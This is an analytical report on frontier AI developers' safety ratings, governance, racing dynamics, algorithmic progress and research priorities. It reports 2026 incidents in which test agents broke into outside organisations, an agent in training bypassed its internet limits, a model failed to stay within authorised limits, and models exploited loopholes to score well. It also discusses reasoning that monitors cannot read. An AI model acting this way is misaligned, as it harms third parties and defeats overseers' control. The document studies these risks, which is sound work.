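No developer does well on either scale. In the institute's index, the leaders get only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, but a company could score 51% by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. SaferAI gave its third-highest score, 24%, to G42, whose framework it had helped to write.

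### Testing the ratings

SaferAI's scores measure documents by design, and a developer may do more or less than it promises in them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits) even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Their score for Anthropic is out of date because it covers a version of the company's policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

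The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* includes some behaviour, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks, but relies mainly on what companies publish. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it leaves out spending on securing model weights because companies seldom disclose it. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Reviewers for the previous edition (2025) had already noted a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice.

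Testing the models directly produces a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One of its tests measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But when attackers hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read, two other Google models resisted best. Such tests show how a released model behaves, but not whether its developer protects the weights or who can stop a launch.

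The ranks depend partly on the weights. SaferAI puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI because of governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI 35%. OpenAI has the higher average on the other three groups, so it would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally among those groups.

Anthropic's lead in the institute's index is more secure. OpenAI scores higher only on risk assessment, where both get a C+, so it would overtake Anthropic only if that domain carried more than half the total weight. Lower rankings are less secure. The "current harms" domain includes topics such as watermarking and user privacy, which have little to do with catastrophe. Without it, Z.ai's lead over xAI would shrink from 0.23 points to less than 0.1, and might reverse. Rankings also change quickly. Between the last two editions, Meta rose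 from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Using the index to separate the top three from the rest is safer than relying on exact rankings.

Neither organisation reports having checked its scores against later incidents. Incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, just after the evidence for the institute's index ended, allow a rough check of that index. The most serious ones involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-scoring developers. These developers also run some of the most capable models in demanding tests and may disclose more, so this doesn't show that the index has the order backwards. Later checks will be harder to interpret because the 2026 edition added an indicator for past incidents, so a developer's score will partly reflect its incident record.

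### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack probably ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

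On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Both companies then stopped some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves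 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses took time, though perhaps not much. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capability index.

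The pauses also came after both companies had weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. A developer with a weaker pledge may still pause, as these two did, but a pause that management chooses after an accident gives outsiders less assurance than a rule that would have required one beforehand.

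The same events can be used to criticize or defend both companies. A critic can point out that their controls failed, that Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and that Anthropic's incidents went back more than three months. A defender can reply that both companies published damaging facts and gave up working time, and that OpenAI's incident also led to independent reports by the research groups METR and Redwood.

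A disclosed incident may not show whether a developer is careless. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and discloses 90% of its incidents, while a careless one has a 30% chance and discloses 30%. Each then has a 9% chance of disclosing an incident, so a disclosure doesn't help tell them apart. If outsiders would have discovered every incident anyway, an incident is three times as likely to come from the careless developer, and an analyst who started with even odds should put the chance of carelessness at 75%. For each incident, the analyst should therefore ask whether the public would have learned of it without the developer's help. For the Hugging Face incident, the answer is partly yes, because the victim reported the attack, but OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

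### Who can overrule management

Internal safety bodies often lack final authority. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

Anthropic's prospectus describes in unusual detail who controls the company. According to Daily Sabah, one special share, called Class F, carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, and a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote it. If all seven take part, four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would gain control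 only once enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust serves good corporate governance, not AI safety.

Founder control protects safety decisions from investors who want faster growth, and Anthropic says it concentrates control because of the need to reduce AI's risks. Founder control offers little protection if the founders misjudge a risk or come to care more about winning. An analyst who trusts the founders may count the structure in Anthropic's favour, but should put more weight on how the founders behave than on the trust's formal powers.

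Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company) on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Outside pressure is therefore much more likely to get Anthropic to accept scrutiny than to slow down alone. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety, which would be natural in a document meant to attract investors.

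Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic sued, two courts reached different results in separate cases, and both sides are appealing. This is good evidence that the company will defend some limits even when it loses business by doing so. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the dispute concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reviewers for the institute's index still criticised Anthropic's remaining military work.

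### A model of the race

A developer that behaves well might still increase total risk by making its rivals hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem, in which $n$ teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

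A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. With $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and with $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means skill matters more than taking risks.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, the two are equal:

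$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses full safety. The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
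| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. More teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This would count against publishing the capability rankings described in the previous section.

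*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Emery, Park and Trager, finds that this result depends on the slightest lead guaranteeing victory. If luck also matters, public information can make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. But teams still compete harder when they learn they are close, and the leading developers' models have recently been only weeks or months apart. The reply also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the losers, since they tend to be the weaker teams that take the fewest safety precautions. Open-weight developers a few months behind the leaders could be in that position.

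The prospect of a larger shared catastrophe does not necessarily make developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which developers fear coming second more than they value waiting, so they race however large the catastrophe would be. The pauses of 2026 fit poorly with a strong version of that claim, because OpenAI stopped work while Anthropic was close behind. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic stopped some of its own work in the same months.

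### Whether a careful developer helps

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same preferences, so their model contains no safety-minded developer. Suppose we add one to a two-team race where everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the capability gap is 0.1, and enmity is 1. Without a safety-minded team, the stronger team's safety is the gap divided by enmity, or 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the weaker team will never cut its safety, and the stronger team knows this, the stronger team can choose full safety and still win. If instead the stronger team won't cut its safety, the weaker team wins by cutting its own by slightly more than 0.1, and the chance of disaster is about 10%.

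In this version of the model, a careful developer lowers risk because its rival can rely on its restraint. If it would cut corners when a competitor got close, it would be no different from any other entrant, and the race would be as dangerous as before. Anthropic's decision to make its pause pledge depend on its lead therefore matters more in the model than its first place in the ratings. Even a reliable pledge would do little to ease a race between two other developers, which is consistent with Gan's result on restraint by a single developer.

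Anthropic introduced the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. Supporters of safety-minded developers can cite this increase as a case of rivals copying them, though government pressure may explain much of it. All twelve companies also promised governments that they would publish a policy, as part of the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit.

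Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of one developer influencing another. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to them in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). By November, OpenAI had evaluators that Zvi Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. Developers may also influence each other through their staff. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

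Critics can point to competition between developers. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's success with business customers led OpenAI to focus more on the same market. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, thinks the capabilities race has become more extreme while companies have backed away from earlier commitments. Developers may also follow each other's bad examples. Four have weakened their pause pledges, some citing what competitors might do, although nobody has shown how much they influenced each other.

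Whether a careful developer lowers total risk depends heavily on how it affects its rivals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of being first and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. If a rival is first instead, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and rivals would take the developer's place if it didn't exist. Leaving aside any effect on timing, the developer's own care lowers total risk by 1 percentage point. That benefit disappears if the extra competition raises the rivals' chance of catastrophe to 11.25%, and doubles if the developer's example lowers it to 8.75%. Nobody can yet measure effects on rivals that precisely, so a funder has better grounds for supporting a specific practice that rivals are likely to copy, such as embedded evaluators, than for helping a careful developer grow.

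## Finding the capability research that matters most

A company's safety practices mostly affect its own models, but a new training method can change every developer's models within months, as reasoning models did. Most new methods change very little, and the few that matter can look ordinary at first. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- How much capability does the method add per unit of compute?
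- Does that gain grow as developers use more compute?
- How quickly can other developers adopt it?
- Does it remove something that safety depends on, such as reasoning that people can read?

A gain in capability per unit of compute brings dangerous capabilities closer. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. The product of the two, called effective compute, then grows twelvefold a year. A single method worth a threefold gain is worth about five months of progress:

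$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 12} \approx 0.44 \text{ years}$$

If others would have found the same method six months later, most of the speedup from the method disappears. Capabilities that developers reach during those six months arrive up to five months early, but later ones arrive no sooner unless the early gain also sped up other research.

A method can affect catastrophic risk even if it adds no capability. In the first section's example, a monitoring method cut total risk from 11 points to 9.9. A training method that made this monitoring useless would add those 1.1 points back. The same questions apply to safety research that also raises capability.

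### Compute-equivalent gain

People usually quote a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute. If $A$ is the old method and $A'$ the new one, the gain $f(C)$ satisfies

$$\text{performance}_{A}(C) = \text{performance}_{A'}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)$$

The single number is the value of $f$ at one particular $C$.

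Their main example is the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. Both learn to predict text, and their loss measures how bad their predictions are. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

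The gain grew because the two losses fall at different rates. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain loss, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9. Above that floor, the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ and the Transformer's in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$. Solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A gain that changes with compute is called scale-dependent. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale, and one test could measure it.

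### What drove past progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of overall progress. It collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which better methods make parameters and data more productive by a constant percentage each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the cumulative gain at about 22,000-fold.

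The formula falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of its creators, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Other estimates he collected of the annual gain range from 3-fold to 20-fold. His own guess, including post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

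Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version (ablation). The biggest gain, 87%, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 67%, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 44%. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies over training gave less than 5%.

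Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, gives a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, much as a Model T engine might do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Anyone who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

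These gains are far smaller than 22,000-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues examined the effect of scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then extrapolated the fitted curves to a typical large training run in 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
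| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

(The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The "everything else" row already allows for the overlap between components.)

Chinchilla rebalancing is a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. This rebalancing and the Transformer together account for 88% of the reconstructed total. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from these two, whose benefits grew as developers bought more compute.

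### How far to trust the reconstruction

The 3,360-fold total depends on extending curves from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that the effect of scale might change at larger scales. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two large changes still account for most of the progress throughout that range, so their share is more certain than the total.

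Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and very little time learning to tune large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

The reconstruction could also err in the opposite direction, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites later work that found larger gains that grow with scale. One study put the gain at 7-fold at 10²² operations, and another at 20-fold at only 10²⁰. They can't both be right about how fast the gain grows, but both suggest that scale matters even more than the reconstruction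 implies.

The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data may explain some of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of data collections and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both the oldest and newest recipes were Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change. Patel and Han also warn that large models may be less sensitive to data quality, and that better recipes may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

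### Who gains, and what a compute limit would do

If gains grow with scale, the same published idea helps a large developer more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with only 10¹⁶ operations might have gained about 20-fold from better methods, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given it over ten years. Developers at the frontier gained thousands-fold. A new scale-dependent method should therefore raise the leaders' chances of being first more than those of smaller developers, even if everyone can read about it on the same day.

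Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps developers who are trying to catch up. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train that model. Someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation does more to spread a capability than to create a new one.

Scale-dependence also affects how well a limit on training compute would work. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the compute needed for a given performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every eight. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, then after two years with a halving time of eight months, the largest permitted run could do what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. With a halving time of 13 months,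 it could do what would have taken 3.6 times as much. The limit would therefore hold back capability for longer than the eight-month estimate suggests, and there would be less need to restrict research as well.

Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would, with today's compute, beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. A funder or regulator who wants to slow capability research may therefore achieve more by limiting compute than by restricting publication while compute keeps growing.

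### Could anyone have recognised the pivotal ideas in advance?

The Transformer would have passed a fairly simple test. Even without its later refinements, it had about a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, while no single component they tested gave even a twofold gain. Testing it at two sizes would have shown that the advantage grew with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture to study and had years of advice on how to tune it. A forecaster in 2017 would have seen a new method for machine translation, and would also have had to guess that predicting text would lead to general-purpose systems.

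Testing at one scale can favour the wrong idea. Suppose method X gives a 1.5-fold gain at 10¹⁸ operations and 2-fold at 10²⁰, while method Y gives 2.5-fold at both. Y looks better in both tests, but if X's trend continues, its gain at 10²⁶ operations will be about 4.7-fold. An error of only 10% in the second measurement could move that projection as low as 3.1-fold or as high as 6.9-fold. Testing at more scales would help, but it takes a lot of compute, which is one reason developers spend most of their research compute on experiments.

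Promising results can also disappear at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. A funder who treated every gain from a small test as a warning would have far too many to track.

Reasoning models would have failed the small-scale test. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so the model must already get some answers right. A batch of 64 attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success if the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a 96% chance if it solves it once in 20. An experiment on a model like GPT-2 would probably have found the method useless, as Ho notes in his post for Epoch AI. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data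 Progress*, likewise attributes the method's later success partly to base models that had become good enough to earn some reward. Yet the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved.

For ideas like this, tracking the obstacle is more useful than tracking the current gain. A forecaster in 2022 could have measured how often ordinary language models solved problems with checkable answers, and expected reinforcement learning to start working once success was no longer rare. Forecasters can do the same today by listing ideas that researchers understand but can't yet make work, then asking what is holding each one back. This method won't predict ideas that nobody has thought of yet.

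### Candidates now

Four current research directions could have unusually large effects on risk. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Direction | Gain per unit of compute | Does it grow with scale? | Spread to other developers | What safety could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Indirect, by finding other gains faster | Probably, as models improve | Slow if the best models stay private | Time to prepare, and human understanding of each change |
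| Continual learning | No agreed measure | Unknown | Fast if published | Confidence that the tested model is the one in use |
| Reasoning people can't read | Mixed in small tests | Unknown | Fast if published | The ability to monitor a model's reasoning |
| World models | Hard to compare with language models | Unknown | Fast where developers publish weights | Tests and monitors designed for text |

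### Automating AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI are using their models to speed up their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the developers' figures and some outside evidence.

| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of how much Claude raises their productivity | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8-fold | Anthropic |
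| How often the model beat human researchers at research decisions | 64% for Mythos Preview, 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | METR |

None of these measures how much faster research is going. Engineers can merge more code without learning more from it, and people often misjudge their own productivity. A 2025 study by METR researchers found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1% or less, but it does show that OpenAI now finds this use of compute much more worthwhile than it did six months earlier.

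Results from tests of research ability are also mixed. Developers report that their models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Outside researchers have found that AI-generated research ideas rate well compared with human ones. But Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt research autonomously and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

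Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers at METR and several universities, ask whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. By this they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even with no more staff or chips. Better models make research more productive, more productive research finds better methods, and better methods produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if these three effects multiply to more than one:

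$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is how much the efficiency of training methods responds to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. The second term, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third, $k$, is how strongly the ECI responds to efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then becomes

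$$e > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

For the feedback to be self-sustaining, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI tools was not clearly above zero. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff say, the increase per point is $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it appears to be getting stronger.

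That conclusion depends heavily on how fast training methods improve:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If Ho's guess of tenfold is right, the 9% estimate would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, and the top of METR's range would give only about 4% per point. The measured efficiency gain may also depend on scale. If growing compute produced much of it, researchers contributed less, so $r$ is smaller and the threshold is higher. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers to collect than for ruling anything out.

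Even fully automated research might not cause a runaway acceleration, because automated researchers might run short of chips for experiments or find that the remaining ideas are harder to discover. Ho leans against a runaway acceleration for reasons like these, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. In response to the common objection that models need data AI can't produce quickly, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

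Even a short burst of AI-driven progress inside a leading company could double its lead. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use to zero would double overall efficiency, and any further gains would have to come from the other process. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a doubling equals a little over three months of progress, which is close to the typical lag between OpenAI and its nearest rival.

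Outsiders might not notice if AI began to speed up its own development. This feedback requires only that models get better at AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely than a general one. Revenue and scores on general benchmarks could then lag well behind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A regulator that could require these figures would learn more from them than from another survey of engineers.

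Forecasts also differ, partly because they concern different events. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

### Continual learning

Today's language models generally stop learning when their training ends. They can use notes or earlier parts of a conversation, but their parameters stay the same. With continual learning, a model would update its parameters while working, much like an employee who improves with experience. Google researchers published one approach, called Nested Learning, in November 2025.

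Supporters see the lack of such learning as a main reason that models with excellent test scores still perform poorly in jobs. Cunningham and colleagues mention that narrow progress could become broad if automated researchers found a way for models to learn efficiently from a few examples during use. The main technical obstacle is that training on new material tends to damage a model's existing knowledge. The potential gain is also unclear, because a model with enough stored notes might do most of the same work without changing its parameters.

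Models that keep learning after release are harder to test for safety. An evaluator tests one set of parameters before release. If these then change every day for every customer, the results go out of date, and there may soon be thousands of versions to check. A developer could reduce the problem by retesting at intervals or restricting what a model can learn from. Forgetting is the obstacle to track, because once models can learn for months without losing old skills, developers will have strong commercial reasons to release them.

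### Reasoning that people cannot read

Reasoning models usually reason in words, which lets people or other models look for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Reasoning in words also limits how much information passes from one step to the next. GPT-2 chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of 50,257, so each piece carries at most about 16 bits. The internal state that produces it contains hundreds of numbers, or thousands in larger models.

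In 2024 Meta researchers built Coconut, a system that feeds a language model's internal state directly into the next step instead of turning it into words. In tests with GPT-2, it beat written reasoning on a demanding logic task but did worse on school mathematics. Supporters expect larger benefits once such systems are better developed. Sceptics can point out that written reasoning is easier to train, because developers can prepare examples of it and see where it goes wrong. Much of the extra information in the internal state may also be useless.

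This direction could be important even if the gain is modest, because it would remove readable reasoning, which several developers now use as a safeguard. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep reasoning readable where possible. Developers can agree to this most easily while nobody has shown a large gain from giving up readability. If someone showed a tenfold gain, a developer that kept readable reasoning would fall almost a year behind at the growth rate used above. Funders and regulators therefore have more influence before the size of the gain is known than afterwards.

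### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. For example, it might predict what a camera will see after a robot moves its arm. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, argues that systems need this kind of prediction to reach human-level intelligence and won't learn it from text. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for a robot arm. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes from written descriptions, and World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, builds models of three-dimensional spaces.

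Compute-equivalent gain is of little use for judging this direction, because there is no shared test on which both kinds of model do well. It is also formally undefined when the old method can never match the new one's performance, however much compute it uses, which is roughly what LeCun claims about language models. But people have predicted such ceilings before, and language models have kept improving at tasks that seemed to need more than text. Language models can also process images and video, so the two approaches may merge instead of one replacing the other.

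If LeCun is right, the developers to watch may include some that rank poorly on language and programming tests or don't appear in those rankings. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would also need replacing. An early sign would be a world model that beats the best language-based systems at long, unfamiliar physical tasks after similar amounts of training, especially if its lead grows when both get more compute. Until then, an analyst can give this direction a small chance of being first and keep the groups pursuing it on the list.

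## Finding the safety research that matters most

New capabilities spread because developers want them, but developers may leave out a safety method if it makes their models slower or more expensive. A method that works can therefore still reduce no risk. The value of a line of safety research depends on how much risk the result would remove, whether it is ready before the danger arises, whether the developers that matter adopt it, and whether someone else would have produced it in time.

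In the first section's example, a monitoring method would cut every developer's part of an 11-point total risk by a tenth. Suppose the researchers have a 40% chance of finishing it in time, only A and B would adopt it, and there is an 80% chance that another group would otherwise have produced it. A and B account for 8 of the 11 points, so the expected reduction is

$$0.1 \times 8 \times 0.4 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.064 \text{ points}$$

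That is about a seventeenth of the 1.1 points the method could remove at best. If another group had a 20% chance of producing the research, it would be worth four times as much. These estimates are linked, though, because if one group can easily finish the research in time, others often can too.

### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed attempt to rank safety research comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers in those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, or about 10%. Each respondent picked the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

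- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement, which left 76.

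| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
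| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

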